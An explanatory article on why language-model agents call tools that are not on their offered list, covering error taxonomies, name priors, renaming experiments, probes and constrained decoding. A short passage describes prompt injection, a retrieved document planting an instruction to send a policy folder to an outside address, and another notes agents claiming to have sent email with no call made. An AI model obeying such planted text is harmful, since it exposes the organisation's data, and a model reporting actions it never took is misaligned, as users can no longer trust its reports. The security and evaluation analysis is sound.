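# Calls to nonexistent tools by language-model agents, and what their rate says about a tool interface

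## How an agent calls a tool and what counts as a nonexistent one

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by writing text and by using tools to act on files, databases, mail or other software. A tool is a function that the model can call by name. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, reads its calls, runs them and returns the results. Sometimes a model calls a tool that is not on the list. Researchers who test agents count these calls, often under the heading "tool hallucination" or "tool misuse", and on several benchmarks the strongest models now make few or none.

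### One call from start to finish

Suppose an office assistant has three tools. A user asks it to find the refund period in the company's policy and email it to Dana, whose address the user supplies.

| Name | Description | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Returns the text of a file | `path` (text, required) |
| `search_docs` | Searches the company's documents and returns the paths of matching files | `query` (text, required); `limit` (whole number, optional) |
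| `send_email` | Sends a message | `to`, `subject`, `body` (text, all required) |

These three rows are the offered list, the tools that the harness shows the model for the current task. The harness may also be able to run tools it doesn't show, such as a `delete_file` function that it offers only to administrators. Its registry is the set of all the tools it can run, offered or not. The right-hand column is an informal version of a schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's arguments, their types and which ones are required.

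Real systems use much the same parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives every tool a name that uniquely identifies it, a plain-language description and an input schema. A harness fetches these from a server by sending a `tools/list` request. The response may change over time and may depend on the user's permissions, so an offered list can differ from the registry for ordinary reasons.

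The harness puts the list into the model's input next to the user's request, and the model generates something like this:

```json
{"name": "search_docs", "arguments": {"query": "refund period"}}
```

To call a tool, a language model produces a structured request, and other software carries it out. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." In Anthropic's format, described in *Handle tool calls*, the request contains the tool's name, the tool's input and an identifier for matching the result to the call. The model generates the name token by token, like the rest of its output. If `search_docs` appears in the model's input, the model is likely to generate that name, but it can still generate a different one unless the harness uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema.

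Next the harness checks the request. In *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at Salesforce to sort tool-use errors by type, the harness first tests whether it can parse the request, then whether the name is among the available actions, then whether the arguments have the right names, and then whether they have the right types. It runs the function only if the request passes every test. An invented name fails before the argument checks begin, because a tool that does not exist has no schema to check arguments against.

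In the example, the search succeeds and returns `policies/refunds.md`. The harness adds that result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model calls `read_file` with that path, gets the text, and calls `send_email` with the answer. It then writes a sentence to the user without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

If the model had begun with `lookup_policy` instead, the harness of Kokane and colleagues would have replied with a list of the actions that do exist, and the model could have picked one and carried on. The MCP specification classes an unknown tool as a "protocol error", like a malformed request or a server fault. It classes problems such as a departure date in the past separately, as "tool execution errors". Under the specification, harnesses should pass execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself. They may pass protocol errors back too, but they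 don't have to, on the grounds that the model is less likely to recover from them. So a model may recover quickly from a call to a nonexistent tool in one harness and be unable to continue in another. The call may also be missing from the transcript that an evaluator later reads.

### Which failures count

In what follows, an unknown-tool call is a call whose tool name is not on the offered list. The test compares one string with a short list of strings and asks nothing about whether the call made sense. Applied to the refund task, it sorts the usual failures like this:

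| Failure | Example | Unknown-tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| The name exists nowhere | `lookup_policy` | Yes |
| The name is in the registry but was not offered | `delete_file` | Yes |
| A misspelt or shortened real name | `search_doc`, `Send_Email` | Yes |
| A real, offered tool that does not suit the task (a wrong-tool call) | `send_email` to Dana, asking Dana what the refund period is | No |
| The right tool with invented arguments | `send_email` to an address that nobody supplied | No |
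| A claimed result with no call behind it | "I have emailed Dana", and no call in the record | No |

A model may output the same tool name whether the tool exists but was not offered or does not exist at all. *In harmony with gpt-oss*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, found that the model calls `apply_patch` each time it edits a file, whether or not anyone has defined such a tool. Whether that call names a hidden function or nothing at all depends on the harness. If the harness looks names up in its full registry, a call to the unoffered `delete_file` will run without logging an error, and only someone who compares the calls with the list of offered tools will find it.

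Counting error messages can also overstate the number of unknown-tool calls. The software vendor Narrative documents an "UnknownTool" error that appears when the server's tools change after the harness lists them but before it sends a call, or when only some machines behind a load balancer have the tool. In both cases the model correctly used a name from its list and the server was at fault, so this is not an unknown-tool call in the sense used here. Narrative gives the error the code −32601, while the example in the MCP specification has −32602, so a count based on a single code could miss some errors.

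Misspelt names are harder to classify than they look in the table. MCP recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so a strict lookup rejects `Send_Email` if the tool is named `send_email`. Prefixes cause a similar problem. When a harness gathers tools from several servers, two of them may offer a tool named `search`, and MCP suggests adding a server identifier to the front of each name to tell them apart. A model that drops the prefix has shortened a real name. Some harnesses repair such near misses before the lookup. Near misses still belong in the count, but they are worth recording separately, because a model that writes `search_doc` has very probably used the tool list, while a model that writes `lookup_policy` may not have.

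Detecting a wrong-tool call requires someone to decide which sequences of calls would have been reasonable. A string comparison cannot show that emailing Dana to ask for the policy was a poor choice when `search_docs` was available. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, write out acceptable sequences for each task in advance and flag valid calls that fit none of them. The result depends on how well they foresaw the reasonable sequences, a weakness that a name check does not have.

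An agent can call a tool by its correct name but invent some of the arguments. A schema that forbids extra fields will reject a `send_email` call with an invented `priority` field. Schema validation usually cannot detect an invented value, such as an email address that nobody supplied, because the schema requires only that the address be text.

A claimed result adds nothing to the count of unknown-tool calls or to the total number of calls, because the agent made no call. An agent that announced every result and called nothing would have no unknown-tool calls at all. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, and labelled a response "Tool-Skip" when it contained no valid, executed call. Skips made up between 11.8 and 28.5 percent of responses, depending on the model. The label covers more than false claims of having used a tool, and by its wording it would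 also include a call to an invented name, since nothing executes such a call. Another label, "Output-Fabrication", does not cover the announced email, because it applies when the model did call the tool and then added invented details that the tool had not returned.

### Three meanings of "tool misuse"

An evaluation that reports little or no "tool misuse" may be reporting on any of several different things.

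*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of generated code, uses the term "hallucination misuse" for methods and parameters that a model makes up. In its example, a model wrote a Java program that called `setCubic`, a method that does not exist, instead of the valid `checkIntervalContains`. An agent makes the same error when it invents a tool name.

In work on agents, misuse more often means breaking a tool's input contract. Sigdel and Baral use it for errors such as malformed calls, missing required fields and values outside a permitted set. They write a call as a pair, c = (name, args), and define interface validity as whether args conforms to C(u), the contract of the tool u. Taken literally, that definition does not cover a call to `lookup_policy`, because there is no tool u and therefore no C(u). Their more detailed list of failure modes includes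 a wrong tool name, so they were aware of the case. Their later benchmark, *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), injects schema changes, rate limits, timeouts, authorization failures and misleading error messages. It tests how agents cope when a real tool returns errors or changes its schema, so a good score on it would be weak evidence about whether an agent invents tool names.

Security specialists use "tool misuse" in yet another sense. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, defines it as attackers using deceptive prompts or commands to get agents to abuse their tools while "operating within authorized permissions". Tool misuse is second on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises it as agents using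 legitimate tools to produce destructive outputs. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts instructions such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them and send the affected data outside the organisation.

The office assistant could go wrong in the same way. A document that `search_docs` returns might contain a planted instruction to send the whole policy folder to an outside address, and the assistant might comply using `read_file` and `send_email`. Every name would be on the list and every argument would fit its schema, so an evaluator counting unknown-tool calls would correctly record none, though a security reviewer would also be right to record a serious case of tool misuse.

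### "Tool hallucination" and the classes that share it

The other common label is "tool hallucination", and much of its current vocabulary comes from a classification that first circulated in December 2024. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides tool hallucination into two types with two subtypes each, though it did not coin the term.

Tool selection hallucination concerns which tool the model calls and when. Its "type" subtype covers calls to a tool unrelated to the task and calls to a fabricated tool that is not in the available set. Its "timing" subtype covers repeated calls, as when the assistant runs the same `search_docs` query again and gets the same result. Tool usage hallucination concerns how the model uses a tool it has selected. "Format" errors include invalid JSON, wrong parameter names, missing required parameters and values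 of the wrong type. "Content" errors are invented values, such as the email address that nobody supplied.

So `lookup_policy` and a pointless `send_email` fall into one class. That is defensible for Xu and colleagues, who wanted to train models to hold back when the conditions for a good call are not met, either by switching tools or by asking the user. That remedy suits both errors. The grouping suits a study of interfaces much less well, because only the fabricated name shows that the tool list failed to restrict the model to its contents. A model that makes an irrelevant call has chosen badly from the tools on the list.

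Xu and colleagues replaced the tools that the task needed with unrelated ones in 348 of their 958 test tasks. A model that calls any listed tool in such a task commits a type hallucination by their definition, even if it copies the tool's name correctly. A model could therefore have a high rate of type hallucination without inventing a single name, so their observation that type and content hallucinations were the two most frequent of the four subtypes does not show how often models invent names.

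Later work mixes the classes in other ways. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, counts wrong tool names together with errors that arise while a real tool is running. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) combines malformed and unsupported calls in one rate of "invalid tool use", and reserves "hallucination" for web addresses in the final answer that lead to no valid target on GitHub. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, merges hallucinated function names with incorrect numbers of calls, on the grounds that both are failures to identify the right tool. *StateMirror* (2026) found hallucinated tool calls in 43.9 percent of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and linked them to assumptions that the agents had not checked against their actual environment. Its category seems to cover much more than wrong names, and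 would probably include a call to `read_file` with a path that does not exist.

The "incorrect function name" category of Kokane and colleagues is the closest of these measures to an unknown-tool call. They define it as hallucinated function names that are not part of the list, and they count it separately from every kind of argument error. A reader has to check what a figure from almost any other source includes before treating it as a rate of invented names.

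A count of zero calls to nonexistent tools doesn't by itself show that the interface is clear. Suppose an evaluator records a thousand calls by the office assistant, and every name is on the list. The three tools may have such clear names and descriptions that the model has no reason to stray from them. Or nine hundred of the calls may have been to `search_docs`, in tasks where it was the obvious choice, and no task needed a fourth tool.

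## Why models produce tool names that are not on the list

Language models are trained on a great deal of code, and often on recorded tool calls as well. This training makes some tool names more probable than others for a request such as "find the refund period", even before the model sees a tool list. The name that a model tends to produce for a request when it sees no list is its name prior.

Listing tools in the prompt makes their names more probable, usually enough that the model generates one of them. But if the model learned a strong prior for a different name in training, it may generate that name anyway.

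### Models that call another product's tools

In the best-documented case, gpt-oss calls `apply_patch` even when the harness doesn't define it. *In harmony with gpt-oss* found 860 calls to the undefined tool in public logs of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, on a benchmark of software repairs. The study's author, Borislav Mavrin, attributes them to training, because `apply_patch` is a built-in tool in OpenAI's software. The errors stopped after Mavrin copied the tool from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and added it to the list.

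Mavrin then looked for other tools that the smaller gpt-oss-20b had learned by giving it 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs with no tool definitions. The most frequent calls were to `container.exec` (4.8 percent), `repo_browser.print_tree` (3.4 percent) and `repo_browser.apply_patch` (1.2 percent). Prompts about exploring a repository produced a call to `print_tree` 29.4 percent of the time with no tools defined, and 98.6 percent once Mavrin had defined it.

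Asking the model which tools it had was much less informative. The model mentioned more than 170 names in the `repo_browser` family, most of them in under 2 percent of answers. `delete_file` appeared in 8.8 percent of answers, but the model never called it in 1,201 samples without tool definitions. A few other invented names, such as `read_file` and `list_files`, were variants of tools that the model did call. The variants disappeared once Mavrin defined the three main tools.

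The position of the list also mattered. The model called the tools reliably when they were defined in the system message, which opens the conversation, but not when they were defined in the developer message that follows it. So a harness can define a tool correctly, in a place its documentation recommends, and still have little effect on which names the model generates.

Mavrin describes the behaviour as "a strong prior, not a hallucination". This fairly describes the cause, but the 860 calls still count as unknown-tool calls.

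There is less evidence from other products. In the OpenAI forum thread *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*, a developer reported a call to an unlisted tool named `browser`. A reply attributed the call to training on old ChatGPT conversations, in which a tool of that name existed. This is one person's guess, but it is consistent with the gpt-oss case.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, gives each model the file-editing format it had in training. According to Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one requires extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Heule and Katz give no figures, and the mistakes they describe include more than wrong tool names. The software developer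 Armin Ronacher suspects that better-trained models may adapt less readily to unfamiliar tools because their priors are stronger.

### Measuring the prior

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured name priors across many requests and then tested what happens when a tool list conflicts with them. They took 300 requests from three public sets of tool-use tasks, removed the tool lists, and ran six models ten times on each request, with some randomness in the sampling. They call this "closed-book elicitation". The strength of a model's prior for a request q is the share of the ten samples that contain the most common tool name:

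S(q) = max over t of (number of samples for q that name tool t) / 10

If a model produces `get_exchange_rate` seven times and `convert_currency` three times, the strength of its prior is 0.7. With no tools to choose from, mean strength over all 300 requests ranged from 0.61 for Mistral-7B to 0.78 for Qwen-3.5-27B, so these models typically produced the same name six to eight times out of ten. The measure captures only consistency, so a model can have a strong prior for a name that no real software uses.

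Qi and colleagues then gave each model matched pairs of tool lists. In the aligned setting, the correct tool had the name that the model preferred. In the conflicting setting, they replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had a different name, a reworded description and the same arguments, so both lists contained a correct tool.

In the aligned setting, Llama-3.1-8B selected the wrong tool or an unavailable one for about 5 or 6 percent of requests, whether its prior was weak or strong. In the conflicting setting, this error rate rose from 18.3 percent in the fifth of requests with the weakest priors to 79.0 percent in the fifth with the strongest. The other five models showed the same steady rise.

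Within one model, requests with stronger priors produce more errors, but models with stronger priors do not necessarily make more errors than other models. Llama-3.1-70B had a stronger average prior than the 8B version (0.75 against 0.69), yet its error rate was lower in the fifth of requests with the strongest priors, at 63.2 percent. The larger model seems to have been better at following the list despite its stronger priors.

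### What happens when a tool gets a new name

The conflicting setting changes the name and the description together, so it can't show which matters more. To separate the two effects, Qi and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 1,000 requests and six versions of each tool list, with at most ten tools per list. For a request about the euro-dollar rate on 1 January 2022, the correct tool was `currency_conversion.get_rate`. One version renamed it `fx_historical_lookup` but kept the same description and arguments.

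The table gives the percentage of requests with an error. The four stronger models are DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all tested with their reasoning mode off.

| Version of the list | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Four stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 19.4 | 3.9–8.6 |
| New tool name | 50.4 | 47.5 | 19.6–31.4 |
| New description | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.1–14.6 |
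| New argument names* | 46.1 | 43.4 | 20.2–27.8 |
| New name, description and argument names* | 59.6 | 56.8 | 28.4–39.1 |
| Two or three similarly named tools added | 38.0 | 36.0 | 13.6–20.3 |

\* These rows also count errors in the arguments, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Changing only the name more than doubled the errors in the two small models. The stronger models made fewer errors throughout, but their errors increased by a larger factor. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose from 3.9 to 19.6 percent.

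These figures count both unknown-tool calls and wrong-tool calls as errors, so none of them is an unknown-tool rate. Qi and colleagues define the two separately in an appendix, as "fabrication" and "misselection", but report only their sum.

The mix of wrong-tool calls and calls to nonexistent tools seems to vary a lot between the example lists. After the renaming in the currency example, the list still contains `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`. A model with a strong prior for names of that form could easily call it, which would be a wrong-tool call. In another example, `send_email` becomes `msg_dispatch`, and the only other tool on the list is `search_recipes`. If a model gets this one wrong, it has very probably called `send_email`, which is no longer on the list.

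The totals give a rough upper limit. Unless the new names somehow reduced the number of wrong-tool calls, they added unknown-tool calls on at most about 28 percent of requests in the small models and 16 to 23 percent in the stronger ones.

The test is also severe. Qi and colleagues required each replacement name to share no content words with the original, so they ruled out `get_currency_rate` as too easy. A human developer might also find some of the replacements, such as `msg_dispatch`, worse than the originals. A company that changed `send_email` to `email_send` should expect a much smaller effect.

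In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) changed names in the opposite direction, towards names the model was already likely to produce, and they did count invented names separately. They gave a model a tool's description and sampled 32 possible names. For each candidate, they counted how many of the others were nearly the same, allowing differences of up to a fifth of the longest candidate's length. They called this count "peakedness" and gave the tool the name with the highest count. The harness translates between new and old names, so nobody has to retrain the model or rewrite the tool.

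The test used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80.0 percent, and other kinds of error by only 18.8 to 24.0 percent. This is the most direct evidence that a mismatch between learned names and listed names causes unknown-tool calls, at least in small models. A good part of the increase in the renaming experiment therefore probably consisted of invented names, though this result doesn't show what share.

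### Evidence from inside the models

A model might generate a learned name because it failed to process the list, or because it processed the list but gave it too little weight. Qi and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell conflicting requests from aligned ones using the activations at the last input token, before the model began generating its call.

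The best probes were right 87.2 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6 percent for Qwen-3.5-9B. Among conflicting requests, their scores also predicted errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 19.6 percent in the fifth of these requests with the lowest conflict scores and 81.2 percent in the fifth with the highest. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list from the input, the probes' accuracy fell to about 53 percent, close to chance. The probes therefore depended on the combination of request and list, so the model had processed the list at least enough to relate it to the request.

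The probes might simply detect unusual names. To test this, Qi and colleagues used new names close in meaning to the preferred one, such as `retrieve_weather_data` for `fetch_weather_info`. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.24 for aligned names, 0.41 for these close paraphrases and 0.81 for conflicting names. Novelty therefore explains some of the signal, but probably less than half. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind.

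Their intervention is stronger evidence because it changes what the model does. When a probe's score was high, they increased the model's attention to the tool names and descriptions, that is, the weight those tokens have in computing the next token. With the new tool names, the error rate fell from 50.4 to 8.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 47.5 to 7.1 percent for Qwen-3.5-9B. Increasing attention to randomly chosen parts of the input helped much less. This suggests that the unmodified models had the information they needed but gave it too little weight.

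*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found a similar signal by comparing activations with a stored pattern for each tool. The comparison was used to rank calls by their risk of error before the model generated any token. The result adds little to the case, because each model made only 10 to 19 errors in the test, and replacing the riskiest calls with the tool that the activations favoured lowered accuracy.

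### Training that strengthens the prior

If models follow their priors too readily, training them to make better tool calls might help. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods, including the one by Xu and colleagues. Three retrain the model, and two adjust its activations while it runs. All five had been trained or calibrated on tool lists with the original names.

On the original lists, the methods lowered the error rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points. On the other five versions, they raised it by an average of 2.7 points per version. When the tools were renamed, every method did worse than the unmodified model. Gorilla had one of the largest reductions on the original lists, but with Llama-3.1-8B it also had the largest increase on the renamed ones, from 50.4 to 58.9 percent. No method significantly lowered the average error rate over all six versions.

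To find out why, Qi and colleagues repeated the closed-book elicitation after applying each method. Where the preferred name had stayed the same, the prior had become stronger, by between 0.04 and 0.14 on average. The methods that strengthened it most also did worst across the six versions. This correlation is based on ten combinations of method and model, but a further test supports a causal explanation. One method adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and Qi and colleagues removed the part of that vector that pointed in the direction of stronger priors. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain on the original lists remained, and the average error over all six versions fell from slightly above the unmodified model's to slightly below it.

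A sixth method, RoTTuning, does better by training models on lists with altered tool and argument names. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on renamed lists from 50.4 to 35.3 percent. But the error rate rose by 3.7 points when only the description changed and by 5.1 points when the list contained similarly named tools, changes the model had not seen in training.

These results make it hard to interpret a low rate from a system trained and tested on the same tools. *ToolRLA* (2026), for instance, reports that invented calls fell from about 8 percent to under 1 percent. The system combined training with a complete list of valid names at every step and a check that reports unknown names back to the model. The measurement used held-out tasks from a single benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the rate would stay low if someone renamed the tools.

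### Long names, old names and long lists

Some invented names are copies of names on the list with a part missing or changed. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a travel-planning benchmark whose tool names follow a fixed pattern. Its five-step tasks have a library of 90 tools, many of which differ only in a suffix. In one error the paper describes, a model called `Attraction_Finish` instead of `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps`. In another, Qwen3-14B called `Attraction_Finalize_from_Step1_3Steps`, apparently substituting one verb for another.

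Such errors were rare even with these awkward names. Qian and colleagues count wrong names together with malformed arguments, and their ten models made 49 such errors, compared with 1,093 calls to real tools whose required inputs were not yet available. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 together had a high rate of invalid calls, mostly from the first two, but only 26 errors in the category that includes wrong names. Long names can probably cause some calls to nonexistent tools, but this benchmark suggests that confusion about the order of steps is a much bigger problem.

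Other names come from earlier in the conversation. In Cursor, a user can switch models partway through a chat, and the harness switches to the new model's tools. The history still contains the previous model's calls, which may name tools the new model doesn't have. If the office assistant's history showed five successful calls to `find_document`, a model that took over with `search_docs` on its list would see the old name five times. Heule and Katz say that Cursor adds instructions to steer the new model away from tools in the history that are not in its own set. They do not say how often models made such calls before, or how well the instructions work. The same thing could happen without a change of model if a server withdraws a tool mid-task.

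When there are thousands of tools, a harness may have to search for a few relevant ones and offer the model only those. In some designs, the model names the tools it wants before it has seen any, and the harness then looks for the closest real matches. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) studied this design and found that between 79 and 99 percent of the names were unique, which suggests that the model was making them up. The search found a relevant tool for 40.6 percent of the names in one group of tasks and 24.8 percent in another.

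This is compatible with the strong priors that Qi and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model can produce the same name nearly every time for one request and still produce a different name for each new request. The harness prompted the model for the placeholder names, so they are not errors in themselves and become unknown-tool calls only if the harness tries to run them directly. A failed search can also cause trouble by leaving the tool that the task needs off the offered list.

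It is less clear whether a long list causes invented names when the model can see all of it. Qi and colleagues kept their lists to ten tools or fewer and left larger libraries to future work. Error rates were higher on their lists with similarly named tools, but the correct name was still there, so many of those errors were probably calls to the wrong listed tool.

### Familiar names and clear names

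A tool's name and description can be clear to any developer and still conflict with a model's prior. Suppose the office assistant's developers rename `search_docs` to `policy_passage_finder` and carefully describe what it returns. The interface is arguably clearer, but a model with a strong prior for `search_docs` may now call a tool that does not exist. If they instead kept the name `search_docs` and cut its description to one word, "Searches", the model would probably still use the right name, and the unknown-tool rate would stay low. But the model would have to guess whether the tool returns text or file paths, and wrong guesses would cause errors that this rate doesn't count.

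The renaming experiment gives some support to both halves of this. Errors in the small models rose by about 28 points when a tool had an unfamiliar name and an accurate description, and by 9 or 10 when it kept its familiar name but had a reworded description. Some of the new descriptions were distinctly less helpful, such as one for `send_email` that began "Push a formatted notification via SMTP protocol".

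Clear names and familiar names overlap, since models learn from code that people wrote for other people to read. Lee and colleagues had two annotators with software backgrounds give tools more intuitive names, and compared these with the names the models preferred. On a test of distinguishing similar tools, Llama-3.2-3B scored 55.0 percent with the original names, 58.6 percent with the annotators' names and 65.7 percent with its preferred names. Qwen2.5-3B did best with the annotators' names, scoring 54.6 percent, compared with 50.0 percent with its preferred names and 48.7 percent with the original names.

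Models also differ in which tool names they tend to produce, so the rate of unknown-tool calls on the same interface can vary by model. A harness that offers `apply_patch` suits gpt-oss, and one that offers string replacement suits Anthropic's models. An evaluator who runs models from both developers on the same tools is partly measuring how closely those tools resemble the ones each developer used in training.

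## How decoding, validation and repair change the count

Evaluators count unknown-tool calls from logs, which contain only what the software around the model, the harness, kept. The harness can block an invented name while the model is generating it, fail to recognise it as a call, change it into a real name, or reject it and run the model again. A published rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can score zero in one harness and well above zero in another.

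The table follows an invented name through the stages where it can disappear. A given harness may have only some of them.

| Stage | What happens to the invented name | Does it still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The software blocks it before the model completes it | No, because the call never exists |
| Parsing | The software does not recognise the call, and drops it or treats it as ordinary text | Usually not |
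| Aliases and fuzzy matching | The harness swaps it for a listed name | Only if the log keeps the original name |
| Silent repair | The harness corrects capitals, prefixes or stray fields without telling the model | Only if the log keeps the original call |
| Rejection | The harness returns an error message | Yes, if the log keeps failed calls |
| Automatic retry | The harness discards the attempt and runs the model again | Only if the log keeps every attempt |

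### Constrained decoding, step by step

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the sampler picks a token. In constrained decoding, the sampler first masks (rules out) every token that cannot lead to permitted text. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1 and picks from those tokens.

Suppose a user asks the office assistant how long a competitor allows for refunds. The answer is on the web, but the harness has no web search tool. With unconstrained decoding, the model would call `search_web` with probability 0.70, `search_docs` with probability 0.20 and `read_file` with probability 0.10. Assume each name is two tokens, such as `search` and `_web`.

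1. For the first token, `search` has a probability of 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90, and `read` has 0.10. Each of them begins a listed name, so the sampler masks neither.
2. After `search`, the model gives `_web` a probability of 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 and `_docs` a probability of 0.22. No listed name begins with `search_web`, so the sampler masks `_web`. Only `_docs` remains, and its probability rises to 1.
3. After `read`, the only continuation is `_file`, so nothing changes.

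The model now calls `search_docs` with probability 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 and `read_file` with probability 0.10. Removing the invented name and rescaling the probabilities of the two remaining full names would instead give 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 for `search_docs` and 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 for `read_file`.

| Name | No constraint | Masking token by token | Rescaling whole names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web` | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
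| `search_docs` | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| `read_file` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two methods differ because the sampler has already emitted `search` by the time it blocks `_web`, so the whole 0.70 goes to the listed name that also starts with `search`. If the invented name had been `lookup_policy`, the sampler would have blocked it at the first token, and both methods would have given the same result.

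The mask guarantees an unknown-tool rate of zero for any model and any tool list. Here the blocked calls have become wrong-tool calls, because the company's own documents are the wrong place to look for a competitor's refund period. If the user had instead asked about the company's own policy, and the model had leaned towards `search_web` only because of its name prior, the mask would have turned the invented calls into correct ones. In either case, the log contains a valid call to `search_docs`.

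A sampler may also constrain only part of a call. Ronacher's *Better Models* (2026) describes the format that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use, in which the tool's name comes first, then a marker for JSON, then the arguments. Software can start enforcing JSON at the marker, but by then the model has already generated the name. If an evaluation is reported as using constrained decoding, the constraint may therefore have applied to the arguments but not the name.

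### What the vendors guarantee

The three largest American vendors make different promises in their current guides, especially about tool names. The guides are Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*.

| Vendor | Setting | Tool name | Arguments | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `strict: true` on a tool | Always one of the provided tools or Anthropic's own server tools | Always fit the schema | Anthropic rejects requests that set strict mode on its computer-use or browser toolsets |
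| OpenAI | `strict: true` on a function | The promise concerns the schema, and the sample code still checks for unknown names | Reliably fit the schema | OpenAI rejects a request whose schema strict mode does not support |
| Google | Mode `VALIDATED` or `ANY` | The model picks from the declared functions, or from an allowed subset | Fit the schema | The response ends with the reason `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` |

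Only Anthropic explicitly promises that the tool name is always valid. An OpenAI help page says strict mode ensures that the generated *arguments* adhere to the schema, and several code samples in OpenAI's developer guide raise an "Unknown function" error if the name matches no function. OpenAI may well constrain names too, but a developer who relies on the wording should keep the check for unknown names.

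The defaults matter as much as the guarantees, because many evaluators will never change these settings. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, strict mode is on by default if OpenAI can convert the schema. Otherwise, the model makes "best-effort" calls, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. In the older Chat Completions interface, best effort is the default. Two evaluators could therefore send the same tools to the same OpenAI model and test it under different decoding rules without noticing. For fine-tuned models, OpenAI also turns strict mode off when the model makes several calls in one turn.

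Google's default mode is `AUTO` if the only tools are the developer's own functions, and `VALIDATED` if the request also includes built-in tools or structured output. Google makes no promise about schemas for `AUTO`, and in one place says only that `VALIDATED` reduces malformed calls compared with `AUTO`. For its newer Interactions interface, Google lists `auto` as the default and says `validated` ensures schema adherence.

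OpenAI and Google also let a developer restrict calls to a subset of the tools without removing the others from the request. OpenAI recommends this because an unchanged tool list is cheaper to process. The request then includes tools that the model is not allowed to call, so an evaluator has to record both the full list and the allowed subset.

Scattered developer reports suggest some caution about names in practice, though they concern older models. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro file_search and function_declarations*, a developer combined Google's built-in file search with a list of functions and got back a call to `query`, which was not on the list. In another thread, *How do I terminate a langchain style loops in Gemini*, a developer had set the mode to `NONE`, which prohibits calls. The response ended with `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, which a Rust library's documentation on docs.rs describes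 as a tool call in a request with no tools enabled. The server stopped this call, unlike the call to `query`.

### Calls that disappear during parsing

A model writes a tool call as text, and a parser has to recognise it as a call. An older edition of Anthropic's *Implement tool use* reproduces the instructions that Anthropic adds to a prompt containing tools, which say that the model's output "is parsed with regular expressions" (patterns for finding pieces of text). If a call doesn't match the pattern, software may pass it on as ordinary prose, and the response looks as if the model had answered without using a tool. If that call contained an invented tool name, it is missing from both the count of unknown-tool calls and the total count of calls.

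Parsers also discard valid calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser took the tool name from the text between the full stop and the colon. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, usually because the conversation history contained identifiers in that style from another system. The parser then found no full stop, raised an error and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by rewriting old identifiers before passing them to the model.

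When the vendor runs the parser, a failed call may not reach the evaluator in usable form. Google Cloud defines `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` to mean that the model generated an invalid function call. *Have any one encountered gemini 2.0 flash tool calling MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL*, by truthintale, describes a case in which the model wrapped two calls to `get_product_price` in Python `print` statements. The response's list of tool calls was empty, and the attempted calls appeared only in an error message. A harness that counts entries in the list would have recorded no calls.

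This also prevents the harness from helping the model correct its call. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, a developer asked Google to return invalid calls as normal responses, so that the application could tell the model which tool it had called incorrectly and how to fix the call. Google advises developers to always check the finish reason, and an evaluator who doesn't will mistake some failed calls for empty responses.

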